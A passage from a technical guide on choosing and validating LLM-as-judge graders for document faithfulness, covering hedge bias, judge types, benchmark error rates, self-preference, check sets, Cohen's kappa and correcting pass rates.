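Even with a clear rule, a judge model may react to the hedge instead of the claim. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests this in a set of experiments called EMBER. The researchers took 2,000 answers to general-knowledge questions and made versions that expressed certainty, such as "I am confident that", or doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but". GPT-4o inserted the phrases, and people checked that the results sounded natural. Each judge then received the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer, and marked that version correct or incorrect. The added phrases didn't change the substance of the answers, so they shouldn't have changed the verdicts.

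The table gives the share of 844 correct answers by GPT-4 that each judge accepted.

| Judge | No added phrase | Certainty added | Doubt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

When answers expressed doubt, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell by 19 points and Llama 3 8B's fell by almost half, while GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more of them. Most of the judges also rejected more of GPT-4's incorrect answers when those answers expressed doubt, so the doubt made them more likely to reject answers in general, not better at spotting errors.

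People hardly reacted to the phrases. Nine annotators, three for each version, judged a sample of 100 answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% without added phrases, 87.3% with phrases expressing certainty and 87.0% with phrases expressing doubt.

The bias was large enough to reverse a comparison between models. When Llama 3 70B chose between answers from a stronger and a weaker GPT model, it preferred the stronger model's answers 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added expressions of doubt to those answers, that fell to 22.8%. Changing the judge's prompt reduced the bias somewhat but didn't eliminate it.

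These results are from 2024, and all five judges are now out of date, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a current judge. EMBER also differs from document grading in how a judge should treat hedges. In EMBER, a good judge ignores the hedge, because "I'm not sure, but it's 53" gives the same number as "It's 53". In document grading, the difference between "may" and "will" can decide the verdict, so a judge that ignores hedges would do well on EMBER but miss every case of strengthening.

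A better check for this job uses the same claim with and without a hedge, against a document that hedges it and one that doesn't mention it. For the distribution centre, that gives four combinations:

| Document | Answer: "may reach capacity" | Answer: "will reach capacity" |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "may reach capacity" | Accept | Reject |
| Doesn't mention capacity | Reject | Reject |

A judge that treats doubt as a sign of error will tend to get the top left cell wrong. One that treats speculation as opinion will get the bottom left wrong, and one that ignores hedges will get the top right wrong. A few dozen sets like this, built from real documents, would show which of these habits a judge has.

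### Five questions for a hedged claim

The grader keeps the hedge and any condition in the claim, then works through these questions in order.

1. **Does the answer attribute the claim to the document?** If it does, and the document contains nothing of the kind, reject the claim as contradicted. Otherwise continue.
2. **Does the document make this claim itself?** If so, accept it as long as the answer is no more certain and no wider in scope, and keeps the document's conditions. Reject it as strengthened if not. If the document doesn't make the claim, continue.
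3. **Does something specific in the document point to it?** Try swapping the key detail for a similar one. For a conditional, suppose that the condition is true first. Accept the claim if a reader would draw it from the document at that level of certainty. If the document merely fails to rule it out, continue.
4. **Does the answer present it as its own inference and give the passages behind it?** If not, reject it as hedged speculation. If so, continue.
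5. **Did the user ask for a forecast or an opinion?** If so, accept the inference, provided that the passages are accurate and bear on it. If not, reject it and record it as a marked inference.

The claim "If demand holds, the company may expand into Indiana" fails at the fourth question, while "The distribution centre will reach capacity in 2027" fails at the second.

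## Choosing an automated judge

Checking every claim by hand is slow, so anyone with more than a few dozen answers to grade will probably want an automated judge. A judge makes a false pass when it accepts an unfaithful claim or answer, and a false alarm when it rejects a faithful one. The judges researchers have tested make many errors of both kinds, and changes that reduce one kind often increase the other.

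### Three kinds of judge

An entailment classifier is a fairly small model that reads a passage and a claim and estimates the probability that the passage entails the claim. Its developers train it on pairs labeled with the correct verdict. The user picks a cut-off, often 0.5, and counts every claim above it as supported. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, used a classifier to check 9,226 claims by a research assistant small enough to run on a laptop. In one set of results, 69% of the claims counted as supported with a cut-off of 0.3 but only 51% with a cut-off of 0.7, so a classifier's support rate means little without the cut-off.

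Many of these classifiers can't process a long document all at once. Chaganti's classifier scores the claim against one window of text at a time and keeps the highest score. That works for the claim about the grocer's 12 stores, which a single sentence in the annual report can settle. It could fail on the claim about the $40 million increase if the two revenue figures are in different windows.

A span detector marks the words in an answer that lack support. If the document supports only the first half of "revenue rose to $540 million, helped by 12 new stores", the detector would ideally mark only the second half. Some detectors label every word or word fragment, while others write out the unsupported text. They learn from answers in which people have marked the errors, or from answers with errors that a model deliberately inserted.

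The third kind is a general-purpose language model with a prompt that contains the document, the answer and the grading rules. It needs no extra training, can read long documents, and can give reasons for its verdicts. Changing the policy on outside facts or hedges only requires editing the prompt. However, it costs more to run than a small classifier, and its broad world knowledge can interfere with judging what a document supports.

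### How they compare

Huang and Lane compared seven methods of these three kinds in October 2026. Their benchmark pools 6,461 examples from six existing datasets in which people had marked the unsupported words. Three of its six tasks resemble answering from a document: summarizing, answering questions from a passage, and writing text from structured data. The others are writing biographies, answering open questions, and translating.

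Each method's score is its F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the words flagged by the method that human annotators also marked, and recall is the share of the annotators' marked words that the method flagged. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

Two detectors in the table, the RAGTruth detector and LettuceDetect, were trained on the RAGTruth dataset. The FaithBench column uses the hard summaries that Bao and colleagues collected.

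| Method | RAGTruth answers | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench summaries | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth detector | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| FAVA | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| PsiloQA | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted, with reasoning | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

The RAGTruth detector has the best average score, but RAGTruth supplies about 41% of the benchmark, including every example in two of the six tasks. The detector does much worse on most other data. GPT-5-mini's scores are all far below the detector's best scores, but they vary least from task to task.

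The two entailment classifiers, MiniCheck and AlignScore, score whole sentences, so they don't appear in the table. When Huang and Lane scored every method by sentence, GPT-5-mini averaged 0.69, the RAGTruth detector and LettuceDetect 0.64 each, MiniCheck 0.63 and AlignScore 0.60.

Trained detectors seem to learn how common errors are as well as what they look like. In PsiloQA's training data, 96% of the examples contained a hallucination, and the detector flagged far too much in datasets where errors were rare. The RAGTruth detector learned from summaries with few unsupported words and flagged too little elsewhere. Unfamiliar formats also cause errors. When the source was structured data, about three quarters of the sentences that AlignScore flagged had no error, and it missed more than half of the sentences that did. Annual reports are full of tables, so anyone grading answers about them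 should test a classifier on claims from tables.

#### Letting the judge reason

Every prompted model that Huang and Lane tried did better when it could reason before answering. GPT-5-mini's average score rose from 0.43 to 0.50, and the average for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, rose from 0.30 to 0.44. Qwen3-4B improved most on answers in which the annotators had marked nothing, where its score rose from 0.13 to 0.67. Without reasoning, it often flagged sound text.

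An automatic search for better prompts helped on some tasks and hurt on others. It had only five examples per task to learn from, which is probably too few.

Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, also found that reasoning helps. They gave four large models from 2024 a set of documents and summaries and asked them to list every unsupported statement. Reasoning step by step raised the average F1 from 0.46 to 0.60. But when each model first had to decide whether the summary contained any error at all, the share of errors it found fell from 57% to 42%, because the models too often judged summaries to be error-free. It is better to ask the judge to list errors and fail the answer if it lists any.

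Splitting each summary into small facts and checking them separately gave an average F1 of 0.55, slightly worse than asking for the whole list. The gap was large for Gemini 1.5 Pro but tiny for GPT-4o. This is another reason not to split claims too finely. The models also often flagged omissions, although the prompt told them to check only what the summary contained, so a grader should expect some false alarms of that kind.

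#### What the prompted judge missed

In Huang and Lane's data, the annotators had marked 10,066 spans. GPT-5-mini flagged at least part of 7,542 of them and missed the other 2,524 entirely. Huang and Lane had another model, GPT-5.4, sort the missed spans by cause:

| Cause | Share of missed spans |
|---|---|
| Labelling error by the annotators | 64% |
| Overgeneralisation | 14% |
| Unsupported detail | 11% |
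| Misattribution | 7% |
| Subjective language | 3% |

If GPT-5.4 was right about the labelling errors, GPT-5-mini missed about 11% of the genuine hallucinations instead of 25%. But no person checked these categories, and the two models come from the same company. Both may mistake a correct label for an error when the labelled fact is true but absent from the document. The 64% is therefore weak evidence that the annotators were wrong, although human labels contain many mistakes.

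The smaller categories are more useful to a grader. A judge's prompt should name these faults and give an example of each.

### Why high accuracy can mean little

The two versions of FACTS Grounding show how hard it is to find a good judge for whole answers. For the first, Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts on each of their three judges and kept the one that best matched the human labels. With those prompts, the judges that passed fewer unfaithful answers also rejected more faithful ones: GPT-4o passed 32% of the unfaithful answers and rejected 17% of the faithful ones, compared with 45% and 11% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 56% and 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

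Jacovi and colleagues didn't choose prompts by accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right. For GPT-4o, they chose a prompt that was 80.5% accurate over one that was 83.7% accurate but passed 98.4% of the unfaithful answers. Since most of the answers were faithful, a judge could be right most of the time by approving almost everything.

They used macro-F1 instead, which is the average of the F1 score for the faithful answers and the F1 score for the unfaithful ones. The unfaithful answers therefore count for half of the result, however few there are.

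Cheng and colleagues tested newer models on 320 answers for the second version. Their published rates imply that 252 of these answers were faithful and 68 unfaithful, so we can calculate the number of errors behind each score. The first row of the table shows a hypothetical judge that approves every answer.

| Judge | False passes (of 68) | False alarms (of 252) | Accuracy | F1, faithful | F1, unfaithful | Macro-F1 |
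|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 68 | 0 | 78.8% | 88.1 | 0 | 44.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 58 | 3 | 80.9% | 89.1 | 24.7 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, old prompt | 45 | 19 | 80.0% | 87.9 | 41.8 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt (chosen) | 35 | 42 | 75.9% | 84.5 | 46.2 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5, new prompt (chosen) | 22 | 69 | 71.6% | 80.1 | 50.3 | 65.2 |

GPT-5 rejected 115 answers, of which 46 were unfaithful, a precision of 40%. Those 46 were 68% of all the unfaithful answers, which is its recall. Its F1 is therefore 50.3 for unfaithful answers. Its F1 for faithful answers is 80.1, and the average of the two is 65.2.

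Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy of any judge in the test, but it caught only 10 of the 68 unfaithful answers. The two chosen judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, were less accurate than the imaginary judge that never rejects anything, but they are far more useful because they caught 33 and 46 of the unfaithful answers, respectively.

Very different judges can also get nearly the same macro-F1. The last three judges in the table are within half a point of one another, but Gemini 2.5 Pro made twice as many false passes as GPT-5 and about a quarter as many false alarms. With only 68 unfaithful answers, a half-point difference is also too small to be meaningful. A grader choosing a judge should look at the two error counts and decide which error does more harm. GPT-5's 69 false alarms may be acceptable if a person reviews every rejected answer, but probably not if a program deletes rejected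 answers automatically, since 60% of the answers GPT-5 rejected were faithful.

### Judges that fill gaps from memory

Language models have trouble recognizing that a document doesn't support a claim when the claim matches what they learned in training, such as "Ohio has more than 11 million residents." Peisakhovsky and colleagues looked at 150 errors that each of their four models had missed. For all four, the most common kind was a correct detail that the document didn't contain. In one example, the document says that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary correctly names the asteroid as Ryugu.

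To test whether knowledge was the cause, the researchers had people replace the true details with false ones of the same kind, such as a different British city for London. The documents supported neither version, so a judge that relied on the document alone would have treated them alike. This time the judge caught the false details in 88.1% of cases. A second look at the original summaries might have caught some of the errors, but probably far fewer. So the judge in that test would probably pass the true sentence about Ohio and reject one that gave the state 30 million residents.

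Entailment classifiers seem less prone to this, going by the INTEGROUND tests with missing evidence. The table gives fuller results from Cheng and colleagues (a different team from the one behind FACTS). It shows how often each judge accepted a claim when the evidence was complete and how often it rejected one when some of it was missing. Random guessing would score 50% on both.

| Source of the claims | Classifier: accepts complete / rejects incomplete | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
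|---|---|---|---|
| Science facts | 87% / 79% | 97% / 34% | 85% / 68% |
| Wikipedia sentences | 55% / 96% | 68% / 85% | 44% / 97% |
| Linked Wikipedia facts (HotpotQA) | 82% / 90% | 82% / 75% | 67% / 95% |
| Linked Wikipedia facts (MuSiQue) | 48% / 95% | 48% / 84% | 31% / 98% |

On the science facts, five of the six language models did worse than chance when evidence was missing, and the worst rejected only 17% of those claims. GPT-4o accepted nearly half of them even when the evidence was unrelated or badly mismatched. The classifier was the better judge on the science facts. On HotpotQA, it accepted as many well-supported claims as GPT-4o and rejected more of the others. But it rejected about half of the well-supported claims in the other two sets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was even stricter on those sets, so strictness isn't unique to classifiers. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

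#### When the document is wrong

A judge's background knowledge can also cause false alarms. If the annual report misprints a figure, a faithful answer repeats the misprint, and a judge whose background knowledge includes the correct figure may reject that answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested something close to this with 13 judges. Each judge had to decide whether an answer matched a reference answer, regardless of whether the reference was true. The researchers then replaced the correct reference with a wrong one, and the judge should have accepted answers that matched the new reference.

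On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the reference answers were swapped for wrong ones. Most of the drop came from rejecting answers that agreed with the wrong reference. Accuracy hardly changed when the swapped-in reference matched the judge's own beliefs, so the judges could follow the task but relied on their beliefs when the reference contradicted them.

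Scores dropped much less for newer models that reason before answering. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% on the same questions. Qwen3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, but the version trained to reason fell from 99.0% to 85.2%. Changing the prompt helped less. A firmer instruction reduced GPT-4o's drop from 49 points to 34, while asking it to think step by step increased the drop to 66.

Many of the swapped references were absurd, such as one that replaced a famous goalkeeper's name with that of a man who had never played football. More plausible swaps lowered GPT-4o's score on the science questions by 22 points and GPT-5's by about one. The judges also worked from short reference answers, not documents. GPT-5's result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a current model would catch the sentence about Ohio. A wrong reference conflicts with what the judge learned in training, whereas nothing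 in the annual report draws attention to a true fact that is missing from it.

#### Keeping outside knowledge out

Some prompts make this problem more likely. The judge in *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, checks each claim against the supplied text "and general knowledge", so the sentence about Ohio could pass even if the judge followed its instructions. The prompt in *Verifiable by Construction* is much safer. It allows only the quoted passage as support, bars world knowledge, and tells the judge to choose the less generous verdict if it truly can't decide between two.

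Requiring a quotation is useful because a program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the document. Ohio's population may be in a judge's training data, but the judge can't quote a passage about it from a report that has none. The judge might still quote an irrelevant sentence, so someone should read a sample of the quotations.

A grader can test a judge for this fault without collecting any human labels:

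1. Add a true fact that the document doesn't contain to a faithful answer, and make a second copy with a false version of the fact. The judge should reject both.
2. Change a well-known fact in the document, and write an answer that repeats the changed version. The judge should accept it.

These tests should use real answers. Valjakka and colleagues gave seven judges six simple, hand-made cases, including a correct answer with a true addition, which their prompt allowed. All seven judged every case correctly, but they then disagreed widely about realistic answers.

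### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may also rate its own answers too highly. Jacovi and colleagues found that the three FACTS judges rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. Part of that gap could be because their own answers were better.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues separated the two explanations by using human scores as a measure of quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then graded all the answers, and three people graded each answer as well. In simplified form, their statistical model is:

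judge's score = judge's general leniency + (sensitivity × human score) + bonus for its own answers + bonus for its family's answers

The last two terms measure favouritism because they capture what remains after allowing for answer quality and the judge's general leniency. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from the same company, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B was harsher on its own answers than on others, especially when judging faithfulness.

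The bonuses were small, but about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were about 0.02 apart on a scale where most scores were between 0.9 and 1. Favouritism therefore matters when a judge is used to rank close competitors, but much less when it is used only to find unsupported claims in one answer. These models are from 2023 and 2024, and a current judge may have a different bias.

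### Using more than one judge

Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend a panel of judges from different model families when no human scores are available. A panel also evens out differences in strictness, which can be much larger than favouritism. Because of these differences, scores from different judges are not comparable, even on the same benchmark. In the first version of FACTS, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 70.8% of o1-mini's answers to the public prompts, while GPT-4o passed 50.2% of them.

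A single judge is sometimes enough. For short factual questions with a known answer, Cheng and colleagues at FACTS found that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone ranked models in the same order as a panel of three. But matching a short answer to a key is much easier than checking a page of text against a document.

The rule for combining verdicts matters as much as the number of judges. FACTS averages its judges' scores, which suits a ranking. A grader who needs a verdict on each answer could pass only the answers that both judges accept. If the errors of the two newer FACTS judges were independent, this rule would cut false passes to about 17% but raise false alarms to about 40%. The real false-pass rate would probably be higher, because language models tend to have learned the same facts and may miss the same unsupported additions. For that reason, an entailment classifier may be a more useful second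 judge than another language model.

A second judge also shows which conclusions depend on the first. A classifier from a different family confirmed Chaganti's main finding that the research assistant's claims were better supported when it saw more of each source. With the first judge, support eventually became almost identical whether the sources were the right ones or the ones a search had returned. That conclusion is less secure, because there was a gap of four percentage points with the second.

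The two classifiers counted almost the same share of claims as supported, 51% and 52%, but they disagreed about a quarter of the individual claims. Similar averages can also hide disagreement between a model and human graders. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which describes a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy, GPT-5.4 and human raters gave average support scores of 1.67 and 1.63 out of 2. Their agreement on individual answers was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.40, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

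### Which judge for which job

For varied documents and questions, the best starting point is a current language model that reasons before it answers. It should be given the whole document if possible, list every unsupported claim, and quote a passage for each claim it accepts. The prompt needs to include rules for grading outside facts, inferences and hedges, since judges can otherwise base their verdict on a hedge instead of the claim.

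A trained span detector suits a large volume of similar answers, such as those from one company's support chatbot, if the operator has labelled examples from that chatbot. The training examples should contain errors about as often as the real answers do. A detector trained on someone else's data is a poor choice until it has performed well on the operator's own data.

An entailment classifier suits cheap, private or high-volume checking of short claims against short passages. It is also a good second check on subjects that are well covered in a language model's training data, such as famous companies or basic science. It is a poor choice on its own for checking sums, comparisons between distant passages, or statements that something is missing from the document.

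A grader ranking models from several companies should use judges from at least two model families and keep the same judges and prompts throughout. If a judge comes from the same company as a leading model, the grader should check whether the ranking holds when that judge is excluded.

If a false pass could do serious harm, as with medical or legal answers, the grader should choose the strictest judge available and have a person review the answers it rejects. That person should also read some of the answers the judge accepts, because even GPT-5 passed about a third of the unfaithful answers in the FACTS test.

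One reasoning model, given a strict prompt and the full annual report, is enough to judge the grocer's six sentences if a person confirms its verdicts. The sentence about Ohio's population needs the most careful check because the judge is most likely to accept it by mistake.

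## Testing the judge against human labels

A judge's published error rates were measured with other people's documents, instructions and answers. Before relying on a judge, a grader should have people label some of the answers the judge will grade, then compare the judge's verdicts with those labels. The labelled answers are called a check set.

### Building a check set

The labellers need written rules before they start. Ding and colleagues note that annotation guidelines often leave open how much common sense or outside knowledge people may use. Without a rule on this, two careful people can label the claim about Ohio's population differently without either making a mistake. The labellers can use the rules for permitted inference given earlier, as long as the judge's prompt contains the same ones.

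A random sample of real answers shows how the judge does in ordinary use, but it may contain few of the claims that judges find hardest. If 3% of claims are hedged speculation, a random sample of 300 will include only about nine. The grader can find more by searching other answers for words such as "may", "could" and "if". Strengthened claims, which state something more firmly than the document does, are harder to search for because words such as "will" also appear in many accurate claims. A better way to find them is to look for hedged passages in the documents and then read the answers that draw on them. The grader should keep these extra claims separate from the random sample, since only the random sample shows how common each kind of claim is.

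A small sample of claims gives only a rough estimate of the judge's error rate. If a judge gets 4 of 20 hedged claims wrong, its true error rate could plausibly be from 8% to 42%. With 20 wrong out of 100, the range narrows to between 13% and 29%. Fifty claims of each important kind is a sensible minimum.

Teams shouldn't use the judge's verdicts to choose which claims people label. They often review only the claims the judge rejected, which reveals false alarms but not false passes. Labellers shouldn't see the verdicts either. The labelling page used for *Averaging Bias* hides the judges' verdicts and any existing labels so that they can't influence the labeller. It also offers "unclear" alongside "faithful" and "unfaithful", which is better than forcing a guess.

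Two people should label every claim separately, then discuss the claims they disagree about. How often their original labels differ shows how hard the task is for people, and the judge should be tested against the labels they settle on. With only one labeller, nobody can tell how many of the judge's apparent errors are the labeller's.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

The simplest measure is the share of claims on which the person and the judge agree. As the FACTS tests showed, it can look impressive when unsupported claims are rare. Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

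kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a judge each label 100 claims:

| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **Person: supported** | 85 | 5 |
| **Person: unsupported** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 claims. Each accepts 90% of the claims, so by chance they would both accept 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1), for a chance agreement of 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each had accepted half of the claims and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

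Mohammadi's results show how agreement can be misleading. He labelled 20 answers and found an unsupported claim in 15. He then scored the same answers with RAGAS faithfulness, a standard automated measure of the share of an answer's statements that the supplied text supports. All 20 scored below full marks, including the five he considered clean. RAGAS therefore matched his labels on 15 of the 20 answers, but a kappa calculated from those figures is zero. It had counted advice, arithmetic on supplied figures and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported. A check set should include faithful answers of these kinds to reveal this fault.

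People don't always agree with each other much either. In *EJAI* (2026), a paper on an AI system for questions about data centres and environmental justice, two people labelled 185 claims as supported or unsupported, with a kappa of only 0.34. When GPT-4o was added as a third rater, raw agreement was 89.5% but kappa was 0.25. With GPT-6 Astra instead, the figures were 86.3% and 0.29. Since kappa was already low between the two people, the low values with a model added are weak evidence that the models are poor judges.

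Kappa also doesn't show which way a judge errs, so a report on a judge should give the number of false passes and of false alarms for each kind of claim.

### Three rounds of checking one judge

Mohammadi's hand checks show why one overall figure isn't enough. In each of three rounds, he picked ten answers at random, each with three parts, and labelled the 30 parts without seeing the judge's verdicts. He never reused an answer.

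In the first round he and the judge agreed on 28 parts, with a kappa of 0.89. Both disagreements involved a correct answer with an extra claim attached, a case his rules didn't cover, so he added the verdict "answered with an added claim".

In the second round, agreement fell to 18 parts and kappa to 0.45. Mohammadi reviewed the 12 disagreements and decided that five were his own errors, mostly about refusals. In three, the judge had clearly missed an added claim. The other four were borderline cases involving advice, emphasis or stronger wording, so he wrote more detailed rules about where a claim begins.

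The third round used those rules and new answers from models told to stay within the text. Claude Haiku 4.5, his usual judge, agreed with him on 20 parts (kappa 0.52), and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed on 22 (kappa 0.61). In three of his ten disagreements with Haiku, Haiku had missed a strengthened answer, and in three others he had wrongly flagged a close paraphrase. He thought Haiku had the better reading in two more, including one where he had overlooked a dropped "most". The last two were borderline.

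The task got harder after the first round, rather than the judge getting worse, because the new verdict covered something the old rules had ignored. Mohammadi and the judge could both easily tell whether a part had been answered, but they had trouble telling whether the answer made a claim slightly stronger than the text did. A judge could have a high overall kappa and still miss most sentences like "The distribution centre will reach capacity in 2027."

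The samples are small, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight. Sonnet beat Haiku by only two parts out of 30, and the only labeller also wrote the rules. These limits don't change the practical advice, which is to report agreement for each kind of verdict and to repeat the check with fresh answers whenever the rules or the judge change.

### Changing the judge

Mohammadi also had Sonnet rescore every answer that Haiku had judged. The table shows the results for answers written without the instruction to stay within the text.

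| Share of parts | Answers by | Haiku as judge | Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered parts answered with an added claim | Haiku | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| | Llama | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | Haiku | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| | Llama | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| All parts handled correctly | Haiku | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| | Llama | 0.44 | 0.32 |

The answers were identical, but Haiku's measured rate of added claims more than doubled when Sonnet replaced Haiku as the judge. Haiku's overall lead over Llama also disappeared. With Haiku as judge, Haiku handled 10 percentage points more of the parts correctly than Llama did, with a 95% interval of 1 to 19 points. With Sonnet as judge, Haiku was 2 points behind, with an interval from 11 points behind to 8 ahead. The two models' rates of added claims, which were almost equal with Haiku as judge, differed with Sonnet as judge.

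Sonnet found more faults than Haiku did in both models' answers, and the increase was larger for Haiku's answers than for Llama's. Haiku may have been lenient towards its own answers, but most of the increase is probably because it was lenient in general. Mohammadi can't separate the two explanations with his data, and he didn't try a judge from another company.

A similar gap appears in *EJAI*, where GPT-4o flagged 7 of the 185 claims as unsupported and GPT-6 Astra flagged 25. The two people flagged an average of 17.5 claims each (35 of their 370 labels). GPT-4o was more lenient than the people and Astra was stricter, which a grader could not have learned from the judges' counts alone.

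### Faults in the human labels

In a check set, human labels count as correct, but people also make systematic mistakes, and some questions have no answer that everyone would agree on.

#### One label for a whole text

Many datasets give each summary a single human label, faithful or unfaithful. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* hypothesizes that people instead accept a summary if most of it is right.

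Five open-weight models judged every sentence in four collections of human-labelled summaries and other answers. Each text received two scores from each judge: the minimum of its sentence verdicts, which fails the text for one bad sentence, and the mean, which gives partial credit. If people also fail a text for one bad sentence, and the judges are accurate enough, the human labels should correlate better with the minimum. They correlated better with the mean for all five judges in two of the collections, and for three of the five in the other two. With the largest judge on HaluEval, the biggest collection, the correlations were 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum.

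One false alarm by a judge distorts the minimum but barely changes the mean, so noisy judges alone could produce this pattern. The researchers worked out how much error their test could tolerate and labelled 492 sentences by hand to measure the judges' error rates, which were between 10% and 29%. All the estimated rates were below the tolerable limit, but in two collections many of the margins of error extended past it. HaluEval doesn't have that problem, but it labels original reference summaries as faithful and altered ones as hallucinated, so its labels are weak evidence of how a person would judge a text.

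The manual review is more convincing. Across the four collections, the researchers checked 78 sentences that all five judges had flagged in summaries labeled "faithful", and 61 were unfaithful. Whole-text labels clearly hide local errors, whether or not people are averaging across sentences.

Labels on single sentences can hide errors too. The researchers split human-approved sentences from two other datasets into smaller claims, and all five judges rejected at least one claim in 14% of the sentences from one dataset and 10% from the other. The researchers checked ten of these sentences from each dataset and confirmed errors in four from the first and five from the second. Several strengthened what the source said. One stated that a city "will" provide land for housing, but the source only recommended approving the terms. Another reported unanimous support for a resolution, but the source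 recorded only that "the ayes have it".

A judge that overlooks small errors can therefore score well against such labels, while the errors a careful judge correctly catches are counted as false alarms. For the grocer's answer, the labellers should give six verdicts, and a program can work out from them whether the whole answer passes. Every claim that people accepted but several judges rejected is also worth rereading. As Ding and colleagues point out, such a disagreement alone doesn't show whether the label is wrong or the claim is truly ambiguous, so a person has to decide.

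#### Claims that interpret the document

Some claims can't be checked against a single passage because they interpret what someone meant. *FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025) studies these claims in conversations between customers and call centres. A typical claim is that a customer chose a dental plan because it covered a specific dentist.

Two annotators without guidelines had a kappa of 0.28. The researchers then told them to break each claim into parts, look for explicit mentions of concrete things such as "plan", and look for explicit or implied evidence of descriptions and feelings. The annotators also had to check separately whether the conversation supported the relation between the parts, such as a cause. This raised kappa to 0.58. It reached 0.82 only after the researchers also removed the claims that the annotators still disagreed on after discussion.

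People could agree on an interpretation when particular words in the conversation implied it. For example, they accepted that a customer who replied "That's great news!" was satisfied. They disagreed about whether a customer who was "concerned" about a missing card was also frustrated. They also disagreed about whether a customer who was happy with a plan's coverage had chosen it for that reason, when the conversation also suggested that the customer was moving house.

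The final benchmark has 410 claims. The researchers left out another 84 that were ambiguous, or 17% of the total, of which 31 were about feelings and 53 about relations. That is reasonable for a benchmark that needs a right answer for every item, but a grader will still see such claims in real answers. For example, "Revenue rose to $540 million, helped by 12 new stores" claims a relation between the new stores and the revenue. The best judge's F1 of 0.86 at finding unsupported claims therefore excludes many claims that would have been hard for it to grade. A check set should give ambiguous claims their own label and report the judge's verdicts on them separately.

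The detailed guidelines didn't help every judge. When the models also wrote out their reasoning, adding the guidelines' steps to the prompt raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.76 to 0.84 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.82 to 0.76. Even if instructions work for people, they should be tested separately on the judge.

Judges may also differ from people on which inferences are acceptable. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models explain in one sentence what the speaker meant in each of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all 3,560 explanations. Three people rated each of a sample of 60 for accuracy, nuance and coherence.

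The researchers then examined the explanations on which the people and the judge differed most. The scores below are out of 5.

| What the speaker said | Model's explanation | People's average | Judge's faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot" | The interviewer is astonished | 4.89 | 2.00 |
| "Because it gave me a negative, and then some support" | An unreliable system frustrated the speaker | 4.22 | 2.00 |
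| "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" | The speaker is describing extensive experience in education | 2.22 | 5.00 |

The judge penalised the explanations about astonishment and frustration for adding something the speaker hadn't said. Han and colleagues see the last case as the opposite fault, in which the judge rewarded wording that stayed close to the topic. It may also be a false pass, because the remark doesn't mention extensive experience.

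These are extreme cases, so they don't show how often such disagreements occur, and the judge is an old model. The people were also rating the quality of an interpretation, while the judge was scoring whether the text supported it. Under a strict rule, the judge might be right to reject the explanation about frustration. The people didn't agree closely with each other either. The reliability of a single person's ratings was about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect, rising to between 0.74 and 0.78 for the average of three people's ratings. For interpretive claims, a third labeller is probably worth the cost.

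### Correcting a pass rate

False passes push a judge's pass rate up and false alarms push it down. If the check set gives both error rates, the grader can estimate the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false pass rate) / (1 − false alarm rate − false pass rate)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to correct the results of screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models. The derivation, also set out in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), is short. The answers that pass are the faithful ones the judge correctly accepts plus the unfaithful ones it wrongly accepts:

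observed rate = true rate × (1 − false alarm rate) + (1 − true rate) × false pass rate

Solving this for the true rate gives the formula.

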